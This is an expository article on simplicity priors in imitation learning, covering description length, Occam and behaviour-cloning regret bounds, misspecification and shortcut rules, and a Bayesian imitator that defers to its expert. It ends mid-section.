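# Simplicity priors in imitation learning: whether preferring simple policies reduces the demonstrations needed

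## Learning from demonstrations and what makes a policy simple

Imitation learning is machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns a task from recorded examples of someone or something else performing it. Engineers use it where showing a behaviour is easier or safer than programming it or writing down a numerical goal for it (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, 2026). Examples are slow and expensive to collect, so there are usually few of them, and many rules of behaviour fit them equally well. An old proposal, a form of Occam's razor, is that the learner should choose the simplest rule that fits.

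Suppose a delivery robot in a corridor receives three yes-or-no readings: whether an obstacle is ahead, whether a wall lamp is on, and whether a side door is open. It can drive or stop. While controlling the robot, a human operator encounters only four of the eight possible combinations of readings. The table lists those four and a fifth that the operator never encountered, along with the action that each of three candidate rules produces for each combination.

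| Obstacle | Lamp | Door | Operator | Stop if there is an obstacle | Stop if exactly one of lamp and door is on or open | Stop only in the two recorded stopping states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | off | shut | drive | drive | drive | drive |
| no | on | open | drive | drive | drive | drive |
| yes | off | open | stop | stop | stop | stop |
| yes | on | shut | stop | stop | stop | stop |
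| yes | off | shut | (not recorded) | stop | drive | drive |

All three rules reproduce the recording, but two of them then drive the robot into the obstacle. The recording omits four combinations of readings, and a rule can choose either action for each, so sixteen rules fit. Exactly eight of them stop in the new state, and the recording gives no reason to favour those eight over the others. A preference for simplicity favours the obstacle rule, one of the eight that stop, because it is the only fitting rule based on a single reading.

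### Policies, experts and regret

A policy is a rule that maps what an agent observes to an action, or to probabilities over actions. The expert is the person or program whose behaviour the learner imitates, and a demonstration is one recorded trajectory of the expert, a sequence of states and actions. A pair is one state and the action taken in it. The horizon, written H, is the number of steps in an episode, so a demonstration with a horizon of 200 holds 200 pairs. Each action helps determine the next state, so these pairs are not independent, and it therefore matters whether a researcher counts demonstrations or pairs.

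Behaviour cloning treats imitation as supervised learning by fitting a policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) formalises the simplest version, in which the learner has a class Π of candidate policies and n demonstrations, and picks the candidate that disagrees with the expert on the smallest share of recorded state-action pairs. A common variant lets the policy output probabilities and favours policies that assign high probability to the expert's actions. Neither version can separate the sixteen rules above, because all of them fit the demonstrations perfectly.

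Performance is distinct from agreement and is measured by reward. J(π) is the total reward that policy π earns on average in one episode. The regret of a learned policy is J(expert) − J(learned), or how much less it earns than the expert on average. The learner never observes the reward. Foster and colleagues do not assume that the expert is optimal, so zero regret means only that the learner does as well as the expert, even if a better policy exists. A learner is more sample-efficient if it needs fewer demonstrations to bring its regret below a given level.

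### Measuring simplicity in bits

"Needs one reading" is an adequate measure for a toy robot, but comparing arbitrary policies requires a common unit, usually the bit. A code gives each policy its own string of zeros and ones, called a codeword. *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (2026) defines a policy's description length, L(π), as the smallest number of bits that encodes it within the chosen family of codes. It also counts the bits needed for a policy's boundary, the places where its action changes. For a thermostat with a thousand temperature steps, a full table takes a thousand bits, while a single threshold takes about ten.

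These codes are prefix codes, in which no codeword is the beginning of another, so a reader can tell where each codeword ends without commas between them. Grünwald gives the codewords 0, 10 and 11 as an example in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*. The set 0, 10 and 01 is not a prefix code, because 01 begins with 0.

Prefix codes obey the Kraft inequality:

Σ 2^(−length) ≤ 1, summed over all codewords.

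The proof in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) treats each codeword as the start of a binary fraction, so that it covers an interval of numbers. The codeword 10, for example, covers the numbers whose binary expansions begin 0.10. These form the interval from 1/2 to 3/4, which has length 2^(−2). A codeword of k bits covers an interval of length 2^(−k). Two intervals can overlap only if one codeword is the start of the other, which cannot happen in a prefix code. Since the intervals don't overlap and all lie between 0 and 1, their lengths add up to at most 1.

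It follows that few policies can have short descriptions. Each policy with a k-bit description uses up 2^(−k) of a total budget of 1, so there can be at most 2^k of them. This limit still holds if we include policies with shorter descriptions, because each of those uses up more of the budget. For example, at most 1,024 policies can have descriptions of ten bits or fewer, however large the class of policies is.

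The inequality also turns lengths into probabilities. Since the numbers 2^(−L(π)) sum to at most 1, a learner can use them as weights for a simplicity prior:

P(π) ∝ 2^(−L(π)).

Each extra bit in a policy's code halves its prior probability. Conversely, any probability assignment P yields a prefix code in which policy π has length −log₂ P(π), rounded up, so choosing a code is equivalent to choosing a prior.

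Suppose that, for the corridor robot, a codeword starting with 0 describes a rule based on one reading. Two more bits identify the reading and one specifies whether the robot stops on yes or on no, making four bits in all. A codeword starting with 1 gives the full table of eight actions and takes nine bits. There are six short codewords and 256 long ones, and 6/16 + 256/512 = 0.875, which satisfies the Kraft inequality. The obstacle rule takes four bits and the other fifteen rules that fit the recording take nine each, so the prior favours the obstacle rule over any one of them by 32 to 1. After the recording eliminates the rules that don't fit, the obstacle rule has 32/47 of the remaining probability, about 68 per cent. The probability that stopping is right in the new state rises from one half to 39/47, or 83 per cent.

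Those figures depend on the code. A code with a four-bit codeword for "exactly one of lamp and door" would make that rule as short as the obstacle rule. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) makes the general point that any predictor corresponds to some description-length function, and so has some kind of simplicity preference. Calling a policy simple therefore means little until someone states the code, and they have to choose it before seeing the data. Grünwald notes that a person who has already seen a sequence can always design a code that represents it as a single 1.

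### Shortest programs and the two-part rule

The most general code is a programming language. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it in a fixed language. By the invariance theorem, which Grünwald reviews, switching between general-purpose languages changes this length by at most a constant that does not depend on the object. With only a handful of demonstrations, the constant can be large relative to the data, and the choice of language can determine which policy has the shortest program. No program can find the shortest program for every input, so practical work uses restricted codes whose lengths a computer can calculate, or upper bounds. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, uses the size of a model's stored file as an upper bound.

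Experts are also inconsistent, and a learner that insists on matching every pair will copy their slips. The minimum description length rule deals with this by choosing the policy that minimises

L(π) + L(D | π),

where the first term is the length of the policy and the second is the length of the data D once the policy is known. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) presents such a two-part code as a message between two parties who both hold the inputs already. In imitation the inputs are the recorded states, so the message has to convey only the expert's actions. An action to which the policy gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits, and a policy that predicts well makes the second part short. Minimising the sum is the same as maximising prior times likelihood, the Bayesian choice of the single most probable policy.

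If each of the robot's policies gives its preferred action a probability of 15/16, encoding an action takes 0.09 bits when it matches and 4 bits when it doesn't. Suppose that in a run of twenty pairs the operator stops once in an empty corridor, for no visible reason, in a state that occurs only that once. The obstacle rule needs 4 bits for itself and 5.8 for the data, 9.8 in total. A full table that copies the odd stop needs 9 + 1.9 = 10.9, so choosing the smaller total keeps the obstacle rule and treats the stop as noise. If that state occurs twice in the twenty pairs and the operator stops both times, the obstacle rule's total rises to 13.7 bits while the table's stays at 10.9, so the table is chosen. The amount of complexity accepted in a policy therefore depends on how much evidence supports it.

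### Sparsity

Many policies are lists of numbers, called weights, that multiply features of the state. Such a policy is usually considered simple if it is sparse, meaning it has few non-zero weights or uses few inputs. Lou and Zhao (2020) use sparsity as their prior in *Compressed imitation learning*. They look for the weight vector with the fewest non-zero entries among those that rank the expert's action first in every recorded state. Finding it exactly is computationally intractable for all but small problems, so they instead penalize the sum of the absolute weights (an L1 penalty), which pushes many weights to exactly zero.

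A sparse vector has a short description because one need only say which weights are non-zero and what they are. With d weights, s of them non-zero and b bits of precision for each, the length is about

log₂(d + 1) + log₂ C(d, s) + s·b bits,

where the first term states how many weights are non-zero, and C(d, s), the number of ways to choose s positions out of d, accounts for where they are. Lou and Zhao expand the four measurements of a pole-balancing task into 500 features. For 500 weights at 8 bits each, a full list takes 4,000 bits. If only five weights are non-zero, the total is 9 + 38 + 40 = 87.

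However, a weight vector can have a short description without being sparse. One line of code can produce a vector of 500 identical nonzero weights. Sparsity also depends on the features: a pure sine wave has nonzero values in nearly every entry of a list of values over time, but in only one entry of a list of frequencies. The L1 penalty is an even looser measure of simplicity because it depends on the size of the weights, not on how many are nonzero. An experiment with an L1 penalty therefore tests one idea of simplicity in one set of features.

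### Where the preference sits in the learner

A designer can make the preference explicit as a prior or a penalty. *Few-Shot Bayesian Imitation Learning with Logical Program Policies* (Silver, Allen and colleagues, 2019) builds policies for grid games out of small programs that each check one feature of the board. Its prior gives higher probability to policies with fewer and simpler checks. Wilson's example is a high-order polynomial with a penalty that grows with the order of each term. If the data fall on a straight line, the fit is a straight line, but the higher-order terms remain available if they are needed to fit the data.

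The designer can instead restrict the class of policies, such as by allowing only straight lines or withholding some of the inputs. In terms of code lengths, this is an extreme prior, which Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) express in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* by giving every rule outside the class an infinite length. The two approaches differ most when the designer has guessed wrong, because enough demonstrations can overcome a finite penalty, but no number of them will lead the learner to a policy outside the class.

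A learning algorithm can also favour simple solutions without being explicitly designed to. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) distinguishes explicit methods such as weight decay, which shrinks a neural network's weights during training, from a tendency towards simple fits that remains without them. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) studies this built-in preference for simplicity and adds that it is probably one of many.

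This makes experiments harder to interpret. A researcher can remove a simplicity penalty and retrain, but the resulting network may still favour simple functions, so the comparison measures the effect of strengthening that preference rather than the full effect of having it. Silver and colleagues combine a restricted language with a prior over the policies it can express, so comparing their complete method with a neural network cannot by itself show which of the two made the difference.

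### Fewer demonstrations and changed tasks

Suppose the wall lamp in the robot's building comes on automatically whenever something blocks the corridor. "Stop if the lamp is on" then fits every possible demonstration there, and it is four bits long, the same as the obstacle rule. Both rules have zero regret in that building, and a robot might learn either from very few demonstrations. In a building where the lamp runs on a timer, however, the lamp rule would cause collisions. If detecting an obstacle took a long image-processing program while the lamp was one bright spot in the picture, the lamp rule would be shorter, and a learner that prefers simple policies would choose it.

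So a learner can master the demonstrated task from few examples and still fail as soon as the task changes. Yang and colleagues give a small example in which the correct rule accepts any string of zeros followed by the same number of ones. If the training strings have at most four symbols, only 01 and 0011 qualify, and a rule that lists those two can be shorter than one that compares the counts. The list is correct for every string of up to four symbols but rejects every longer string it should accept. Gammelli and colleagues describe the same weakness in driving, where a car that has copied an expert's turns can fail at an intersection the expert never visited.

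The robot encounters new states even when the task stays the same. A small error takes it somewhere the expert did not go, the policy is less reliable there, and further errors follow. Gammelli and colleagues call this mismatch between training and deployment covariate shift. Regret on the original task already includes the resulting loss in performance, unlike error on the recorded pairs.

Sample efficiency and success on changed tasks call for different experiments. Researchers measure sample efficiency by varying the number of demonstrations under fixed test conditions, and success on changed tasks by keeping that number fixed while changing the task's layout, length or surroundings. Some experiments do both. Silver and colleagues vary the number of demonstrations and test on new game boards whose size and layout differ from those in training, so a high score from few demonstrations reflects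 both abilities.

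## How description length limits the number of demonstrations needed

Few policies have short descriptions, so a learner that prefers short ones has few wrong candidates to eliminate. The Occam bound uses this fact to give a number of demonstrations sufficient to learn an expert's policy of a given description length.

### The Occam bound

Suppose that the expert is deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in the same state, and that the demonstrations are independent of one another. A wrong policy disagrees with the expert at one or more steps in a fraction ε of the expert's trajectories. A single demonstration misses the mistake with probability 1 − ε, so the wrong policy fits all n demonstrations with probability

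(1 − ε)^n ≤ exp(−εn).

With ε = 0.1 and 50 demonstrations, this chance is about 0.5%. A single wrong policy would therefore probably be ruled out, but out of a million wrong policies, about 5,000 would fit by luck. The learner needs enough demonstrations to make it unlikely that any wrong policy survives. The chance that at least one survives is at most the sum of their individual chances.

Yang and colleagues carry out this sum with the Kraft inequality. Their proof gives each policy π its own limit on how often it may disagree with the expert:

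ε(π) = (L(π) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n,

where δ is the probability of failure that the designer will accept. A policy that exceeds its limit fits all n demonstrations with probability at most exp(−n·ε(π)), which equals δ·2^(−L(π)). The numbers 2^(−L(π)) sum to at most 1, so the total chance that any such policy survives is at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, then, every policy that fits the demonstrations is within its limit.

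The expert's own policy always fits, so the shortest fitting policy is no longer than the expert's. For an expert of L bits, it is therefore enough to have

n = (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε

demonstrations. The learner then finds, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy that disagrees with the expert in at most a fraction ε of trajectories.

Yang and colleagues state the result for independent inputs, each with one correct label. In imitation learning, the independent unit is the whole demonstration rather than each state-action pair, so a policy counts as wrong on a demonstration if it gets any step wrong.

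The proof covers every policy that fits the demonstrations, not only the shortest. Finding the shortest policy is often intractable, but a learner that returns a longer one still has a guarantee, with that policy's length in place of L. *Sharpening Occam's Razor* tightens the bound by using the Kolmogorov complexity of the learner's output given the target, which is the extra information needed to write down the output when the target is already known. For a fixed expert, the sum only needs to include policies the learner might return, and there may be far fewer of these than policies of the same length.

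The probability of disagreement also limits regret. Let the total reward in every episode be between 0 and R. If the expert and the learned policy start in the same state and face the same chance events, they pass through the same states and earn the same rewards as long as they choose the same actions. They diverge in only a fraction ε of episodes, and in each of those the learned policy can earn at most R less than the expert, so regret is at most R·ε. Foster and colleagues prove this for any pair of policies, using the fact that the chance of a disagreement is the same whichever policy is choosing the actions. The bound holds even under covariate shift, because the first disagreement always happens in a state that the expert also reaches.

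### What each bit costs

The table gives the number of demonstrations for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, which means that the learned policy matches the expert throughout at least 90 per cent of episodes, with 95 per cent confidence.

| Expert's policy | Bits | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Short rule | 20 | about 169 |
| Longer program | 200 | about 1,416 |
| Table of 1,000 states with four possible actions | 2,000 | about 13,900 |

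The table of states takes two bits per state. Each extra bit adds ln 2/ε demonstrations, or about seven. The ln(1/δ) term contributes 30 demonstrations to every row, and reducing the risk of failure tenfold would add only 23 more, whereas halving the allowed error ε doubles every number in the last column.

Sparse policies benefit in the same way. The pole-balancing policy with five non-zero weights out of 500 takes 87 bits to describe, while listing all 500 weights takes 4,000. The bound gives about 633 demonstrations for the sparse description and 27,800 for the full list.

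Adding policies to the class only slightly increases the number of demonstrations needed, as long as the expert's description stays short. Yang and colleagues point out that making a class a million times larger adds only about 20 bits to the description of each member. In this example, that increase would add 138 demonstrations.

These numbers of demonstrations are sufficient, but a learner may need far fewer. If a robot always starts in the same place and nothing in its surroundings is random, one demonstration shows every state the expert will ever visit. A learner that fills in a table of 1,000 states will have zero regret after copying that demonstration. The figures of 169 and 13,900 are both guarantees, so comparing them doesn't show that a learner without a simplicity preference would need 80 times as many demonstrations.

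### Behaviour cloning with the log loss

Neural networks usually output probabilities, and engineers rarely search for the shortest policy that fits every pair. Foster and colleagues analyse the method that they use instead, which is to choose the policy in a class Π that minimises the log loss:

Σ log(1/π(a | x)), summed over every recorded state x and action a.

This is the second part of the two-part code, the length of the expert's actions when encoded using the policy. The method omits the first part, the length of the policy's own description, so it doesn't prefer shorter policies within the class. The number of policies in the class, |Π|, measures simplicity instead.

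Their main result for a deterministic expert is that, if the class contains the expert, then with probability at least 1 − δ

regret ≤ 8R · ln(2|Π|/δ) / n.

The proof has two steps. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the environment's transition probabilities and the policy's action probabilities. The transition probabilities are the same for every policy, so minimising the log loss also finds the policy that makes the complete demonstrations most probable. Standard results on that kind of estimate then show that the trajectories of the learned policy and the expert have similar distributions. The measure of similarity is the squared Hellinger distance,

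D² = Σ (√P(τ) − √Q(τ))², summed over trajectories τ,

which is 0 if the two distributions P and Q are identical and 2 if they have no trajectory in common. It is at most 2 ln(|Π|/δ)/n. In the second step, Foster and colleagues prove that regret is at most 4R·D² when the expert is deterministic.

The class of policies of up to 20 bits has at most 2^20 members. With R = 1 and δ = 0.05, this bound requires about 1,400 demonstrations to reduce regret to 0.1, compared with 169 for the Occam bound. The difference comes almost entirely from the constant 8. Under both bounds, the number of demonstrations grows in proportion to the number of bits.

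The bound does not contain the horizon H. An older analysis gives regret of order R·H·ln(|Π|/δ)/n, which for a 200-step task is 200 times larger, apart from constants. That analysis first bounds the share of steps the policy gets wrong. If that share is p, the policy could make a mistake in up to a fraction H·p of episodes, and each of those episodes could add R to the regret. Foster and colleagues directly count the episodes that contain a mistake, which avoids multiplying by H.

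The improvement comes mainly from this way of counting. Foster and colleagues also show that the simplest form of behaviour cloning, which minimises the number of mismatched actions, has regret of order R·ln(|Π|/δ)/n if the class contains the expert and all its policies are deterministic. However, the log loss is more robust when training stops short of the best fit. If the learner misses the minimum by a small amount, the extra regret can be as much as R·H times that amount when minimising mismatches, but only R times that amount when minimising the log loss.

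Regret can still depend on the horizon H through the reward and the size of the policy class. If every step earns up to 1, then R can be as large as H, and regret grows in proportion to H. A policy shares parameters across time steps when it uses the same table or network to choose the action at every step. Without sharing, the learner needs a separate rule for each step, and the description becomes up to H times longer. The table of 1,000 states above takes 2,000 bits if the robot uses it throughout. With a different table for each of 200 steps, the description takes 400,000 bits, and the Occam bound rises from 13,900 to about 2.8 million demonstrations. When there is no sharing and every step earns a reward, regret is of order H²/n.

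Sharing parameters across steps also changes the case for interactive imitation, in which the learner acts and the expert labels the states it reaches. Foster and colleagues show that interaction can improve the dependence on the horizon when each step has its own rule. With shared parameters, no interactive method improves on log-loss cloning for every policy class, though interaction can still help for some. In one construction, the expert's first action is random in a very complicated way, but any mistake is easy to correct at the second step. An offline learner must learn the complicated first step, and the number of demonstrations it needs grows in proportion to that step's complexity. An interactive learner can skip it and learn only the correction. Feedback on the value of each action can help in similar cases. A longer description of the expert therefore increases the number of recorded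 demonstrations needed, but other kinds of feedback may avoid part of that increase.

### Regret with only two possible policies

A very strong simplicity prior might reduce the choice to two policies, which a single bit can tell apart. Foster and colleagues prove that the agent still needs demonstrations in this case. Their example has two states, x and y, and the agent stays for the whole episode in the state where it starts. Both policies choose action a in state x, but in state y one chooses a and the other chooses b. The agent gets no reward in state x, and in state y it gets a reward of 1 for each step where it chooses the same action as the expert.

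An episode starts in state y with probability 1/(56n), where n is the number of demonstrations. Most sets of n demonstrations therefore contain no episode that starts in y, so the learner then has no evidence about which of the two policies the expert follows. If it guesses wrong, it loses all H rewards whenever an episode starts in y. For at least one of the two possible experts, the expected regret is at least H/(448n).

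The bound applies to every learning algorithm, including interactive ones. Preferring simple policies can't help here because the two policies are equally simple and the missing information is about a state the expert rarely visits. The upper bounds above also fall as 1/n, so no general method can improve on that rate. However, the Occam bound for one bit and 95 per cent confidence is 3.7H/n, more than a thousand times larger than the lower bound of H/(448n).

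The example is artificial in that the probability of starting in y shrinks as the number of demonstrations, n, grows, so each n has its own worst environment. In any one such environment, the chance of never having seen y falls exponentially with n, and so does the regret. Foster and colleagues also describe a variant with an extra state that reveals which policy the expert follows. The expert never visits that state, but an interactive learner that deliberately visits it needs only a few episodes.

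### Experts who vary their actions

If the expert chooses actions at random, one mismatch no longer rules out a policy, so the learner has to estimate how often the expert takes each action. The learner needs many observations to distinguish a driver who turns left 50 per cent of the time from one who turns left 51 per cent of the time.

For such experts, Foster and colleagues prove a bound of the form

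regret ≤ c·√(σ² ln(|Π|/δ)/n) + c′·R·ln(n)·ln(|Π|/δ)/n,

where c and c′ are constants and σ² measures how much the expert's random choices affect its later reward. The first term falls only as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations. If the expert is deterministic, or if all the actions it might choose are equally good, σ² is zero and the faster rate returns. In the worst case σ² is as large as R².

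The slower rate is also unavoidable. With only two candidate policies, any algorithm has regret of at least a constant times √(σ²/n) with probability at least 1/8. The number of demonstrations needed for a useful policy can therefore grow as H² when every step earns a reward, even if the class is tiny. A shorter description still reduces this number, since log |Π| appears in both terms.

In these results the learner tries to match the performance of the expert, including any random choices the expert makes. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) considers a harder problem, in which noise corrupts the recorded actions and the learner tries to recover the clean policy. Even if the clean expert is deterministic and the learner knows the noise distribution, the bound on the squared Hellinger distance includes the factor (1 − η)^(−H−2), where η is the noise level and H is the horizon. At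 a horizon of 200, this factor is about 32,000 for η = 0.05 but less than 3 for η = 0.005. The noise therefore does little harm when each demonstration has at most about one corrupted action on average. Beyond that, the factor can outweigh any gain from a shorter description.

### Horizon and complexity in experiments

Foster and colleagues tested the predictions about the horizon in four tasks. In each, they trained an imitator by log-loss cloning on demonstrations from an expert neural network. The imitator started from random weights but had the same architecture as the expert, so the policy class contained the expert. They also rescaled the rewards to keep the range constant as the horizon changed.

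The difficulty of two of the tasks does not depend on their length. In Walker2d, a simulated two-legged figure has to walk to the right, and in Beamrider, an Atari game, the player shoots enemies. Foster and colleagues varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps. In Walker2d the regret hardly changed, as the bound predicts. In Beamrider it fell as the horizon grew, which an upper bound allows but does not predict. They suggest that longer demonstrations helped because they contain more pairs.

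The other two tasks get harder as they get longer. In the Dyck task, a small language model completes a string of brackets of three types, such as "([]){}", and earns a reward of 1 if every bracket closes in the right order. In the Car task, a car moves forward through several lanes and must avoid obstacles and reach a goal. With the number of demonstrations fixed, regret rose clearly with the horizon in Dyck and slightly in Car.

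This is consistent with the theory if the experts also became more complex. To check, Foster and colleagues used the logarithm of the product of the norms of the expert's weight matrices as a proxy for complexity. This proxy rose with the horizon in both tasks, and much more in Dyck than in Car, matching the difference in regret.

The evidence fits the claim that complex experts need more demonstrations, but it is indirect. The horizon and the weight norms rose together, so we can't tell which caused the higher regret. A stronger test would keep the horizon fixed and compare simple and complex experts. Weight norms also differ from description length, since a network with large weights can compute a simple function. The researchers didn't give any imitator a preference for simplicity, so the experiments do not measure what such a preference would add.

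A further check supports the theory's first step, which bounds regret in terms of the Hellinger distance. In one Walker2d training run with 500 demonstrations of 500 steps, policies closer to the expert by this measure earned more reward. Error on held-out pairs predicted reward equally well when the imitator trained with the log loss. With squared error, some policies with roughly the same held-out error earned very different rewards.

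### Long descriptions

The bounds are of little use if the expert's description is long in the chosen code. The Walker2d expert is a small network with 17 inputs, two layers of 64 units and six outputs. It has about 5,700 weights, which take about 180,000 bits to describe at 32 bits each. For that length and ε = 0.1, the Occam bound gives more than 1.2 million demonstrations, while the run above used 500.

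This code treats two networks with almost identical weights as entirely different policies, which is part of the problem. Foster and colleagues therefore extend their bound to infinite classes by counting only policies that differ noticeably in their action probabilities. For policies that apply fixed weights to d features, the squared Hellinger distance is then of order d·ln(B·H·n/δ)/n, where B limits the size of the weights and features. The horizon appears only inside the logarithm. But the bound still grows with the number of weights, so it does not explain why networks with thousands or millions of weights often learn from a few hundred demonstrations. Either these networks have much shorter descriptions than their number of weights implies, or something other than description length is responsible.

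The strength of the guarantee also depends on the designer's choice of code, even when the expert and the demonstrations stay the same.

### Experts outside the class

All the guarantees so far assume that the expert is one of the policies the learner can choose. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) calls this assumption impractical. Allowing only simple policies makes the assumption less likely to hold, because the expert may use information or distinctions that no simple policy uses.

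*Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* (2025) gives an example in which the form of the learner's policies prevents it from imitating the expert. The actions are numbered from 1 to A, and the expert prefers the two extremes, like a driver who swerves hard left or hard right around an obstacle and rarely goes straight. The learner's policies are linear, so their probabilities can only rise or only fall across the range. When there are more than two actions, no linear policy comes close to this expert, however many demonstrations the learner has. The expert is still simple, since its formula needs only one squared term, and it would have a short description in a code that includes squares. A code for linear policies cannot describe it.

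If a policy in the class only comes close to the expert, the result depends on how closeness is measured. Foster and colleagues show that log-loss cloning has no explicit dependence on the horizon under one strict measure, the χ² divergence between complete trajectories. However, that measure may itself depend on the horizon. Suppose the best available policy gives each action of a deterministic expert a probability of 0.999. Over 200 steps it departs from the expert in about 18 per cent of episodes, so its regret is at most 0.18R. The misspecification term in their bound is about 1.6R, which exceeds the greatest possible regret, so the bound guarantees nothing in this case.

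Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study this problem in detail with the Hellinger distance. Their analysis covers both imitation and language models, which learn to predict the next word or part of a word in the same way that a cloned policy predicts the next action. They look for a guarantee of the form

D²(learned policy, expert) ≤ C · D²(best policy in the class, expert) + an error that vanishes as n grows.

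The factor C measures how much worse the learned policy can be than the best one available. For log-loss cloning, C grows at least in proportion to the horizon. If the best policy has a squared distance of 0.0001 and the horizon is 100, the learned policy's squared distance may be about 0.01, ignoring constants, even with unlimited data. Regret grows with the square root of the squared distance, so it could be about ten times larger than for the best policy.

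The log loss can rank a worse policy above a better one because it penalizes very low probabilities heavily. One policy might match the expert perfectly in 99.9 per cent of episodes but give almost no probability to the expert's actions in the rest, while another is slightly wrong at every step. The first policy would usually earn more reward, but a few of the rare episodes can give it a worse log loss.

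Rohatgi and colleagues show that the demonstrations contain enough information to avoid the problem. The ρ-estimator compares pairs of policies on complete trajectories and limits the influence of any one trajectory. Its factor C is constant regardless of the horizon, and its guarantee matches that of log-loss cloning when the class contains the expert. However, it has to search for the policy with the best worst-case result in these comparisons, which is impractical for large classes.

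Practical changes to the log loss can bring C down to roughly H. No method that adds up separate losses for each step can do better in general, even with unlimited demonstrations. The example behind this limit uses a class that misses the expert by only 2^(−H), so it isn't clear how much the limit matters when the mismatch is larger. For a class of linear sequence models, Rohatgi and colleagues prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm can make C grow much more slowly than a power of H. If there are only two actions, efficient algorithms can divide C by any fixed number.

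A small policy class is therefore riskier in long tasks, because the error that remains when the class excludes the expert may grow with the horizon. A prior that gives complicated policies longer codes instead of excluding them avoids this risk, but in the earlier example it requires about seven more demonstrations for each extra bit.

In *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, the learner assumes that the true reward belongs to a known class and looks for a policy that does well under every reward in that class. It therefore doesn't need to reproduce each of the expert's actions.

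### Guarantees for one distribution

Every bound above assumes that the learner faces the same distribution of situations as in the demonstrations. In the building where the lamp comes on with every obstacle, the Occam bound applies equally to the lamp rule and the obstacle rule. A million more demonstrations from that building would not show which rule fails in a place where the lamp runs on a timer.

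Yang and colleagues use the word "shortcut" for a rule that fits all the training data and is shorter than the intended one. One of their examples uses diagrams with two marked points. In the positive examples, the points lie on opposite sides of a single ring, and in the negative ones they lie on separate rings. The intended rule is that the points are exactly half a ring apart, but "the points are connected" fits the training data just as well and is usually simpler. This shortcut fails when the points are on the same ring but not opposite each other.

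They found the same behaviour in a small language model they trained to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions and write out its working. In the training data, a number from deep inside the calculation always equalled the final answer. The model scored 100 per cent on new expressions of the same kind. When the researchers broke the link between the number and the answer, its accuracy fell to 7.0 per cent, and it gave that number as its answer in 92.7 per cent of cases. The result shows that a model can perform almost perfectly on one distribution and fail almost completely on another. It does not prove that description length determined which rule the model learned, because the model learned by ordinary training, not by searching for the shortest rule.

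Wang (2025), in *Generalization Capability for Imitation Learning*, notes that robots typically have to work in far broader conditions than their demonstrations cover. Wang derives a related bound on the gap between a policy's error in training and its error in use. The bound is smaller when the network compresses its inputs and when its weights depend less on the particular dataset. But it assumes that the training pairs come from the same distribution as the conditions of use, so it does not cover the broader conditions either. Wang also warns that a small gap does not help if compression makes the training error large.

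A guarantee for changed conditions needs additional information or a different goal. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) use both in *Learning When to Stop*. Their learner has ordinary demonstrations from the training environment and recordings from the new environment that show the expert's states but not its actions. It may also stop mid-episode. The aim is to stop rarely in the training environment and to have low regret in the new one until it stops.

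Their algorithm picks one policy that fits the demonstrations and uses a small set of other fitting policies as validators. The robot follows the chosen policy and halts when a validator would choose a different action. In the corridor example, the robot might follow the obstacle rule with the lamp rule as a validator. It would halt the first time the lamp was on in an empty corridor, or off in front of an obstacle. The robot cannot work out from the demonstrations which rule is right in those states.

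For deterministic experts, the method needs on the order of ln|Π|/ε² demonstrations and recordings, up to logarithmic factors, as long as the total cost of an episode does not grow with its length. The size of the validator set does not depend on the horizon or on the number of policies in the class. A smaller class still reduces the data needed, but the requirement scales with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, a tenfold difference at ε = 0.1. The method's guarantees extend to experts outside the class but weaken as the mismatch grows.

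Goel and colleagues limit how often the robot stops in the training environment but not in the new one. A robot that stops at the first step in every new environment would meet their requirement for low regret there without ever completing the task.

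## A Bayesian imitator with a prior over programs

The guarantees above treat demonstrations as independent episodes, so the world has to restart after each one. That isn't possible after a real car crash, for example. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, analyse an imitator that learns and acts in one continuous run and can hand any decision to the expert.

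The Bayesian imitator needs neither restarts nor a finite set of states. A policy can depend on the whole history of actions and observations, and the same situation need never occur twice. The expert may also choose actions at random. The main assumption is that the expert's policy belongs to a known list of candidates, which can be infinite. In the paper's example, the list contains every program that computes a policy in linear time, and each program has a prior weight proportional to 2^(−length).

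### Acting only where the likely policies agree

At each step, the imitator does the following:

1. It multiplies each policy's prior weight by the probabilities that the policy gave to the expert's past actions, then rescales the weights so that they sum to 1. It ignores its own past actions, which carry no information about the expert.
2. It ranks the policies by weight. It keeps a policy if that policy's weight is at least α times the combined weight of the policy and all those ranked above it. This leaves at most 1/α policies.
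3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any kept policy gives to that action, and takes the action with that probability.
4. These lowest probabilities usually sum to less than 1. With the probability left over, written θ, it asks the expert to choose.

Suppose the corridor robot has learned from the four recorded states and now meets an obstacle with the lamp off and the door shut. The obstacle rule has 32/47 of the weight, and the other fifteen rules that fit have 1/47 each. If α is 0.05, the robot keeps only the obstacle rule, because the next rule has 1/33 of the combined weight of the two, and so it stops. If α is 0.01, it keeps all sixteen rules. Eight of them never stop in this state and the other eight never drive, so the lowest probability of each action is zero and the robot asks. A low threshold makes the robot cautious but cancels much of the prior's effect, since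 the robot asks even though the obstacle rule has most of the weight.

### What the theorems guarantee

Let w be the prior weight of the expert's true policy. Cohen and colleagues prove that the imitator keeps this policy at every step with probability at least 1 − α/w. As long as it does, the lowest probability that any kept policy gives an action cannot exceed the expert's own probability of taking it, so the imitator never takes an action by itself that the expert would never take.

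This protection requires α to be well below w, which the designer doesn't know. A designer who expects a 20-bit program might set α to 2^(−27), which keeps the probability of losing the true policy below 1 per cent if the estimate is right. If the expert's program actually takes 30 bits, α/w is 8 and the theorem gives no guarantee.

Another theorem limits how often the imitator asks:

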